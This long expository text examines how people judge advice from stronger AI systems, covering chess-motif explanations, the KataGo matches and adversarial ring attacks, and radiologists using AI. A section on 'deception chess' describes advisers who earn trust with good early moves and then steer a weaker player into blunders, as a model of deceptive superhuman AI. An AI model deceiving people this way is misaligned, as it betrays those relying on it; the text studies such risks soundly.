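With ordinary prompting, the eight models averaged 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.031. One of Fable 5's motifs required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5.

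Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, makes the model look for general motifs before it explains any particular move. The model proposes them one at a time, and the program keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain a move, it then ranks the motifs by

general usefulness × fit to this move,

where usefulness is the difference between those two frequencies. The average score rose to 0.235, and Fable 5's score of 0.296 was the highest. In Go, with KataGo as the judge, the method again improved all eight models. Fable 5 went from 0.159 to 0.314. One of the Go motifs compares how many stones each side has in groups that are close to capture.

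These scores are still low. Tossing a coin to answer true or false would average about 0.35, because a coin rarely gets nearly all of a group wrong. A motif tends to give the same answer for similar positions, so when it is wrong, it is often wrong about most of a group. Still, better motifs contain some chess knowledge. When Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better, the sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often.

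The ranking formula favours ordinary advantages over the peculiar reason for a strange move, which may be what a puzzled player wants to know. Players are ahead in material in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, so being ahead in material has a usefulness of 0.56. If it fits only half the examples for a particular move, it still scores 0.28, while a more specialised motif with a usefulness of 0.05 scores only 0.05 even if it fits every example.

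Press and Golubev say their score measures how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish chose its move by searching, and the motifs summarise what tends to follow. This summary can be useful, but the method takes Stockfish's evaluation as given, so it would explain a mistake by Stockfish just as it would a good move.

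Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the ordinary ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices (95 percent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9), so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time. The players chose which explanation better showed why one position was better, so this comparison did not test whether the explanations helped them find a good move or reject a bad one.

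### When some of the advisers lie

An adviser who understands a game better than the listener can also use explanations to mislead. Yudkowsky proposed testing this with chess, as a model of people who take advice from AI systems more capable than themselves. In "deception chess", a weak player faces a stronger opponent while three advisers, all better than the player, suggest moves. One adviser tries to help and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

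Zane (2023), who took part as the honest adviser, described the first game in *Deception Chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The player, Alex, had a strength of very roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale, the advisers 1500 to 1600, and the opposing program, Komodo 12, perhaps 1200 to 1300. If those guesses are right, Alex would have scored about 9 points in 100 games without help. Alex and the three advisers discussed the moves online for two and a half hours, and Alex won.

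But Alex had not worked out whom to trust. Asked afterwards, Alex gave a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. At move 21, this liar had argued that the queen move Zane suggested could get the queen trapped and was probably a plot. Alex played the liar's alternative, which turned out to be the best move. Later Zane proposed a pawn push that led to a simple win, but everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice. The liars had recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust. Komodo then made several simple mistakes, so the liars ran out of chances to do harm.

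The second game had the opposite result. Max, who was new to chess, played a weaker version of Komodo with three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He got confused by chess notation and at least once played a move nobody had suggested. At move 22, short of time, he followed a liar's advice to take a rook with his knight, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. White then took Max's queen. By the end Max was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, but he had thought there was only one liar when there were two.

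Zane organised no more games, so the record is one win and one loss. The players differed in strength, and the loser was short of time and unsure of the notation, so nobody can estimate from these games how often such deception works. One forum commenter thought that detail should favour the honest side, because an invented line of play is easier to catch in a contradiction. But the listener has to be able to follow the line. In the second game, the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, and fell back on general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest adviser.

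Controlled experiments on advice between people have found that they sometimes trust bad advice and sometimes make too little use of good advice. In seven experiments that did not involve chess, two advisers competed for a client. An adviser who told the truth while the client favoured them, but lied while the client preferred the rival, won over more people than an honest adviser did. At chess tournaments in Lebanon in 2023, players had to estimate which side stood better and by how much. They stuck too closely to their first estimates and lost much of the benefit of expert advice, and weaker players lost the most. A more direct test for engines would be to show players good and bad moves, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept each.

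### When a reason is evidence

How much a reason should count depends on how easily someone could have given an equally convincing one for a bad move. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of such a reason if the move is good ÷ chance if it is bad).

A fluent explanation deserves little weight, because a language model can write a plausible plan for almost any move. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of recommended moves are good, and that the adviser can think of a plausible plan for 90 percent of good moves and 80 percent of bad ones. Hearing a plan then raises the chance that the move is good from 50 percent to only 53. A claim the player can check is more useful. If such claims hold up for 90 percent of good moves and 10 percent of bad ones, confirming one raises the chance from 50 percent to 90.

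Given a minute, even Max could have checked a warning that White would take his queen. The reason for AlphaZero's bishop move is harder to check but just as definite, because a grandmaster can put the pawn back on its original square and see whether the queen sacrifice still works. An explanation such as "It improves the placing of White's pieces" is less definite because it rules out very little.

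A player can also test an explanation by using it in new positions, as the four grandmasters did. If it helps her predict the engine's choices, she has learned something about the engine, but her success supports the move only to the extent that the engine is reliable in such positions. If a quiet move's benefit appears twenty moves later, she may have no practical way to check the explanation, in which case the engine's record is a better guide.

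## How humans have beaten or improved on stronger engines

People have occasionally beaten engines with far better records than their own. In July 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He started each game with two handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player puts on the board before play begins.

### A lead of 18.5 points

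In an even game of Go, White gets about 7.5 points to make up for Black's first move. Shin Jin-seo played Black against the Go engine KataGo with two stones already on the board, and KataGo got only half a point. By an engine's estimate, this put Shin 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 percent win rate. According to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three stones would have favoured him.

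The 99 percent figure holds only if both sides play like engines from then on, so Shin's real chances were much lower. The following month, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, discussed the match with the game designer Frank Lantz and said that FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals who get a two-stone handicap. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten an engine of similar strength in practice at this handicap. Many experts would have counted a single win as a success.

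### Three games

KataGo's second move in the first game was strange. A human player would normally have approached Black's corner stone more closely or extended along the side, but KataGo left a gap of three spaces. Shin thought afterwards that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but also made a month of his preparation useless. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. He played too defensively, then tried to compensate by playing too aggressively. At move 103 he tried to split two white groups, and the win rate favoured KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind and with nearly two hours left on his clock.

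Like Kasparov in 1997, Shin was reacting partly to a theory about the machine. The move was probably slightly bad, but it hurt him because it took him away from everything he had prepared.

In the second game Shin kept to his preparation. When KataGo invaded the lower-right corner, he chose a complicated branch of a famous joseki called the flying knife. He followed it for 53 moves without an error, and in about five minutes the two sides had settled a quarter of the board. Morse points out that KataGo cannot account for an opponent who has memorised the answers. The sequence would be very hard to work out during a game, but it was easy for Shin because he had studied it with engines beforehand. It also left KataGo less of the board on which to catch up.

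Shin had promised to avoid fighting, but in the middle game he had a chance to cut White's large central group in two. He could have safely connected his own stones and waited. He checked the clock, saw that he had time, and cut. He said later that he wouldn't have done it if he had been short of time. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the cut at move 102, but Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* puts it at move 160, and International Business Times Australia also places it after move 150. KataGo's counterattack brought Shin's win rate down to 89 percent, and for a while he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

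KataGo opened the third game on a different corner point. Shin knew a reply with a very high win rate in his studies, but after thinking for 2 minutes 25 seconds he played another move to try something new. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* presents this as human free will breaking the machine's perfection. His restraint afterwards probably mattered more. According to 장, he knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple, which impressed the commentator Park Jung-sang. Shin counted the score several times to make sure he was still ahead, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

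He lost about 47 points in the first game, some of them in a last attempt to save it. He gave back 14 of his 18.5 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

Giving up points for safety is close to what KataGo itself may recommend to a player with a large lead. A poster in the 2020 forum thread *KataGo new run* guessed that the moves it suggests for Black in a handicap game suit a player who expects to be outfought. Such moves would be solid, avoid unnecessary fights and perhaps give up a little of the lead when keeping it would require sharper play. But Shin had to decide for himself how many points safety was worth, without an engine's estimate of the score.

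### The limits of the result

Three games say little about Shin's chances in a longer match. If he had won each game with the 10 percent probability that professionals have against FineArt, his chance of winning at least two of three would have been

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent,

so he was probably better placed than that. But with a 30 percent chance in each game, he would have won the match 22 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that he was the favourite, even with two stones.

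KataGo was also not at its strongest. It had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours a game, and the organisers stopped it from computing during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The second game took 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes, so KataGo computed for at most 48 minutes. It would have had about six times as long if it had been allowed to compute throughout the game.

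Morse says the organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. In this mode, the engine treats its opponent as searching less than it does, and plays aggressive moves that a weaker player will struggle to answer. His account is the only evidence that the mode was off, and he finds the odd move in the first game very hard to explain otherwise. If Morse is right, the setting may also explain Shin's remark after the match that AI's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. With the mode off, the engine chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, so it gains nothing by setting traps that such an opponent would see.

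Shin told reporters that he wasn't confident he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones, and that his win didn't compare with Lee Sedol's, The Korea Times reports. He also thought that guarding a lead would hardly win an even game, in which he would have to fight. Morse notes that the 7 points Shin lost in the third game are fewer than the 7.5 that White normally gets as compensation, but he doesn't believe that Shin could therefore have held his own with Black in a game without compensation. Shin's safe moves worked because he had a lead and could lose some points without losing the game.

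### Did Shin read as well as KataGo?

Morse thinks that Shin read ahead better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was its evaluation of positions. A top professional may read out several lines and find that he wins by seven, eight or nine points in positions that look nothing alike. He then has to judge which is best, and Morse says KataGo is much better at that. This is one teacher's opinion from an interview, and he did not measure either side's reading.

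There is good evidence that KataGo's advantage doesn't depend on a huge search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move. That is roughly 64 positions, which a professional could plausibly consider in several minutes. If so, KataGo plays better than a person even when it searches about as much, and the difference must come from what its network has learned. In Seoul, KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, about 400 times as many as it needs for superhuman play.

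But the network also suggests moves, so this evidence can't show that evaluation alone makes the difference. Search also matters, since AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 2,000 points higher with search than with the same network alone.

The games give some evidence against Morse's claim about reading. Shin lost his lead in the first game after he miscalculated in the lower right and KataGo found the one point that captured his stones. Morse himself says that anyone who fights an engine has usually already lost without knowing it. He also describes a game KataGo played against itself, in which he thought it had missed a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead, but the records showed that its search had included the move all along.

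KataGo's evaluation is not always right either. KataGo Books, a site that publishes opening analysis made with the engine, describes a variation that KataGo misjudged in live analysis until a longer search corrected it. Morse is probably right that the engine's judgement matters more than its speed, but his claim that Shin read better than KataGo has much less support. A fair test would give Shin and KataGo tactical problems with definite answers, and separately have them rate quiet positions.

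### A ring of stones

KataGo's worst known failure was also one of evaluation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of the engine, learned only from its own moves, and could check which replies KataGo's policy network would favour. The first version exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. When the researchers blocked this, a second version found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones.

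The attacker first forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. Eventually the attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the encirclement began at move 74 and took more than 100 moves. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

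A person who knows what to look for can see the danger much earlier by checking whether the ring still has room to escape or live. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs learn this easily and can teach novices to defend against it.

At 4,096 visits a move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour a move on a very good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Extra search has limited benefit because the same network guides it. If the network misjudges the ring of stones in every position it scores, the search is unlikely to explore moves that would save it.

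The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional in an even game. An Elo rating can't describe this circle because it represents a player's strength as a single number.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a Go server. Shin had needed to receive two handicap stones, but Pelrine won even after giving the program nine, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

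A program, rather than human intuition, discovered the weakness, but Pelrine understood it well enough to use it against another engine. He beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 positions a move, and other people used the same idea against several more engines. People could work out what had to happen on the board, while the attacking program had trained only against KataGo and adapted to how KataGo played. It won just 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

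### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as starting points for some of its training games, initially 0.08 percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired engine, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested three later defences for KataGo. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added more positions to its training, including some from newer attacks. The researchers built the other two. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. David Wu, who created KataGo, had suggested that the original type judges a group piece by piece and therefore misjudges large groups.

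| Engine | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More than twice as much such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further positions from new attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
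| Researchers' own engine | A transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that none of the defences was enough, but it can't be used to rank them because each engine faced a different attacker. All the attacks still use a ring, though its shape and size vary. The transformer has the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, because an engine that plays only against itself may never have to learn how ring-shaped groups work.

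Another attacker exploited an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 KataGo engine. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting the engine to give away two stones for no reason, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder to mount, and they worked well against attacks the engine had already met. Morse says that the obvious versions of the attack no longer work and that the flaw played no part in Shin's win. He also expects there are many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. The latest engine Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so their results can't show how easy it would be to find a new attack on the one Shin played.

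### Strong on average

A strong engine can have such a simple weakness because its rating reflects the positions that come up in ordinary games, and large rings hardly ever do. Suppose an engine loses every game with a ring, but only one ordinary game in 10,000 has one. The flaw then lowers its win rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who can produce a ring in nine games out of ten will beat it at least 90 percent of the time.

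The experts who relied on KataGo before 2022 were therefore right to trust it in ordinary positions, but they hadn't learned from this how it handled rings of stones. They had no warning from its estimated chance of winning either, which stayed above 99 percent while it was losing. A weaker player who had a reason to check could still catch the mistake by working out whether the ring could escape capture.

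### Amateurs with three computers

Shin and Pelrine played against engines, but chess players have also tried to improve on engines by working with them. In an early match of this kind, in León in 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had a computer to consult. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

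In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could combine people and computers as they liked. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. Kasparov concluded that weak players with machines and a good way of working had beaten both a strong computer on its own and strong players who used their machines less well.

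The amateurs can't have contributed much ordinary chess skill. If a good engine of the time was rated about 2800, the stronger amateur would have scored about 2 points in 1,000 games against it. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the computers, which meant choosing which positions the engines should examine more deeply. The selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search also makes this kind of choice. The amateurs made it from outside the engines, and they could compare several engines and look harder where the engines disagreed.

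Kasparov's lesson has become popular well beyond chess, including in discussions of how doctors should work with AI. But it rests mainly on one tournament, where luck could have decided a few close games. It is also hard to test, because the main evidence that the winners had a better method is that they won. To test it, somebody would have to describe a good method in advance and see whether teams that follow it do better with the same computers.

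### What a person adds in correspondence chess

Today's engines are hundreds of rating points stronger than those of 2005, and even a world champion can rarely improve on their moves by intuition. The best place to look for a human contribution is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. Nearly all top-level correspondence games, including those in world championship finals, end in draws.

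A person can still choose an opening that leads to complicated positions, and decide which lines to analyse for a day instead of an hour. She may also recognise a fortress that the engine scores wrongly. The amateurs did similar things in 2005, but such contributions rarely change a result now. If both sides have engines good enough to draw, the game usually still ends in a draw when one player makes a better choice.

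The small number of decisive games also makes the human contribution very hard to measure. Suppose a person with an engine plays the same engine alone, and in every 100 games wins 4, loses 1 and draws 95. That is a score of 51.5 percent, or an advantage of about 10 Elo points. Clearly distinguishing such a result from luck would take more than 200 games, and a single correspondence game can last over a year. So the draws are compatible with a small human contribution or none, but they rule out one anywhere near as large as Kasparov saw in 2005.

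## Doctors who are shown an AI's reading

A program that reads chest X-rays is usually a neural network, trained on many labelled images, that turns an image into a list of probabilities in a single pass, much as a Go engine's value network turns a position into a win rate. Like most medical AI, it does not search. A radiologist, a doctor who diagnoses from medical images, also works largely by recognition and often can't say exactly why a shadow looks wrong. Doctor and program both judge by something like intuition, and there is no equivalent of a sequence of moves in Go that could settle a disagreement between them.

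Medical AI is wrong often enough that a doctor who disagrees with it has to decide case by case whether to trust it, whereas a Go professional who disagrees with KataGo can assume that KataGo is right. The doctor also may not learn for years whether she decided correctly. Medicine often lacks quick, clear feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

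In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when radiologists work with a deep learning program.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They then moved a slider to show how likely they thought each problem was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two problems: cloudy patches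 in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings showed how each doctor's judgment of the same image changed.

Many chest problems have no definitive test. Apart from imaging, only surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists who judged every case. They counted a problem as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 percent.

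By this standard the AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means it had an 85 percent chance of giving a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the problem than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. The best possible combination of the AI's readings and the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88.

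When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a low probability of a problem, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly could ignore a useless reading, so extra information should never make her worse on average.

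### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A doctor finds 160 of the X-rays suspicious, and 80 of those patients have the disease, so she estimates a 50 percent chance of disease when an X-ray looks suspicious. For one such patient, the AI gives a probability of 30 percent. Given both estimates, how likely is this patient to have the disease?

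If the doctor treats the two readings as independent, she asks how much more common a 30 percent reading is among ill patients than among healthy ones. The AI gives that reading to 30 of the 100 ill patients and 70 of the 900 healthy ones, so the ratio is

(30 / 100) ÷ (70 / 900) = 3.9.

Her own odds were 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 3.9 gives odds of 3.9 to 1, or 79 percent.

The right answer is 33 percent. A reading of 30 percent is high for patients in general, of whom only a tenth are ill, but low for a patient whose X-ray already looks suspicious. The AI analyzed the same shadow the doctor saw and gave a lower reading than it usually gives when the patient is ill, so the doctor should have become less worried instead of more.

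The table covers all 160 suspicious X-rays. Its last column also reduces the AI's weight, as the radiologists did, using the rule

new odds = (AI's ratio)^b × (own odds)^d.

Treating the readings as independent and giving both full weight means that b and d are 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88 for the radiologists. (The value of d makes no difference here, because the doctor's own odds are 1.)

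| AI's reading | Ill | Healthy | Right answer | Treated as independent | Independent, and b = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54 | 10 | 84% | 97% | 72% |
| 30% | 25 | 50 | 33% | 79% | 59% |
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 36% |

When the doctor makes both errors, she moves her estimate in the right direction if the AI is confident, but not far enough. If the AI is unsure, she moves it in the wrong direction. The real radiologists followed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Giving the AI more weight would not fully correct this, because it makes the error in the middle row bigger.

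The researchers chose between models of the radiologists' reasoning by how well each fitted the data, so the radiologists may not have reasoned this way step by step. The underweighting seems fairly secure, though. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds it in a re-analysis of the same data.

### Working next to the machine

Since the radiologists combined the readings badly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its reading. When the AI's reading was confident, the AI alone did better than radiologists who could see that reading, but radiologists did better without its uncertain readings. Even if a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, the best policy involves a radiologist in only 51 percent of cases, and in most of those the radiologist doesn't see the AI's reading.

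This policy depends on the program and the people tested. CheXpert dates from 2019. The five specialists had the clinical history and the AI did not, which probably makes the AI look worse than it would against a standard based on the X-ray alone. The calculation also considers one problem at a time, while a patient may have several. A hospital that lets a program clear X-rays on its own has to know that the program will be as reliable on next year's patients.

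Training might also help radiologists combine the AI's reading with their own. Before the experiment they saw 50 example patients with the AI's output, which gave them little chance to learn when it goes wrong. About 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because a radiologist who doesn't know how often she is wrong can't know when to defer to the AI.

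### Suggestions that were wrong on purpose

The radiologists in that experiment gave the AI too little weight. In other experiments, doctors have shown automation bias by following wrong advice that they could have rejected.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying what they show. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

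| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, still got most of these mammograms wrong.

The radiologists rated every image with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. The gap between the last two columns reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Following advice can also make sense. Anyone who copied all the suggestions in the second set would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70 percent. A beginner who gets 60 percent right by herself and can't tell which suggestions are wrong would do better to copy them all, even though she would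 then miss every planted error.

Thirty percent is also a high error rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the readers were responding to a simulated product. A real system that erred less often would cause fewer mistakes, but its users might check it less carefully.

Experts did better in a smaller experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Perhaps an expert can dismiss a false mark more easily than a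 false category because a mark shows her exactly where to look, and she can recognise a normal variation there. This is only a guess, though, because the experiment had so few readers.

Trainee radiologists described a similar difference in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They sometimes changed a mammogram's rating because the AI's output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust. A doctor who is simply reassured has learned nothing new about the patient, whereas one who looks at the image again may find her own reason to agree.

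### Three departments in one hospital

In an experiment, doctors have to look at the AI's output. To see what they do with it at work, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022). They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. The radiologists made their own judgment before clicking to see the AI's result. In most cases the result differed from theirs, and none of the tools explained its results.

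The lung specialists regularly used the AI's results. They were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans, which show the chest in hundreds of thin slices. When the AI circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued, as a blood vessel does, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule does. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, although the doctors were examining the scan.

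The breast specialists mostly dismissed the AI's results. They examined over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each, and the AI flagged many spots they had already judged harmless. Its marks did not help with their harder problem, which was deciding whether an abnormality was cancer. One specialist said of the tiny calcium deposits, "They all look identical to me," though the AI had marked only some of them.

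In the third department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. The AI gave an age but did not show which bones the estimate was based on. The radiologists either ignored the age or accepted it without much thought.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to what the doctors did, especially the extra time the lung specialists spent. But the lung specialists also had an easier claim to check. A circle on a CT scan shows a doctor where to look, and the scan contains plenty of other evidence. She can only check a bone age by estimating it again. The lung specialists also thought the tool detected things they missed. One said she always wanted to go back to it because it occasionally found "something real".

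Nobody knows whether ignoring the AI harmed the breast patients, because the researchers had no long-term results. In one case, a radiologist recalled a woman for more images because of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Following the AI might have spared her the visit, but without later results for such patients, one can't say how often the AI was right not to mark a spot.

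Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) ran a much larger and longer study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. They tracked over 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some radiologists still overruled it half the time, and others almost never did.

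The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its readings. The falling rate fits both explanations. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a moderate number of wrong diagnoses. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the radiologists caught the AI's false alarms as often in the second year as in the first.

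### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have names for both tendencies, and the founding experiments come from outside medicine. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their bonus to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

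Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. People estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

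Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm fail, and they had to choose between it and a human forecaster, often themselves. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen their algorithm fail, and they could take as much or as little of its advice as they liked. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, while the breast specialists had spent years looking at marks they considered useless.

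### When two are better than the better one

A hospital that buys an AI tool may hope that a doctor using it will perform better than either the doctor or the tool alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI do better together by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some participants were doctors, and many were students or people recruited online.

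Differences are given in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better one, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This test is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. But luck can hardly explain the contrast between +0.46 and −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column, added here, gives the score of someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had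 it, assuming their errors were independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

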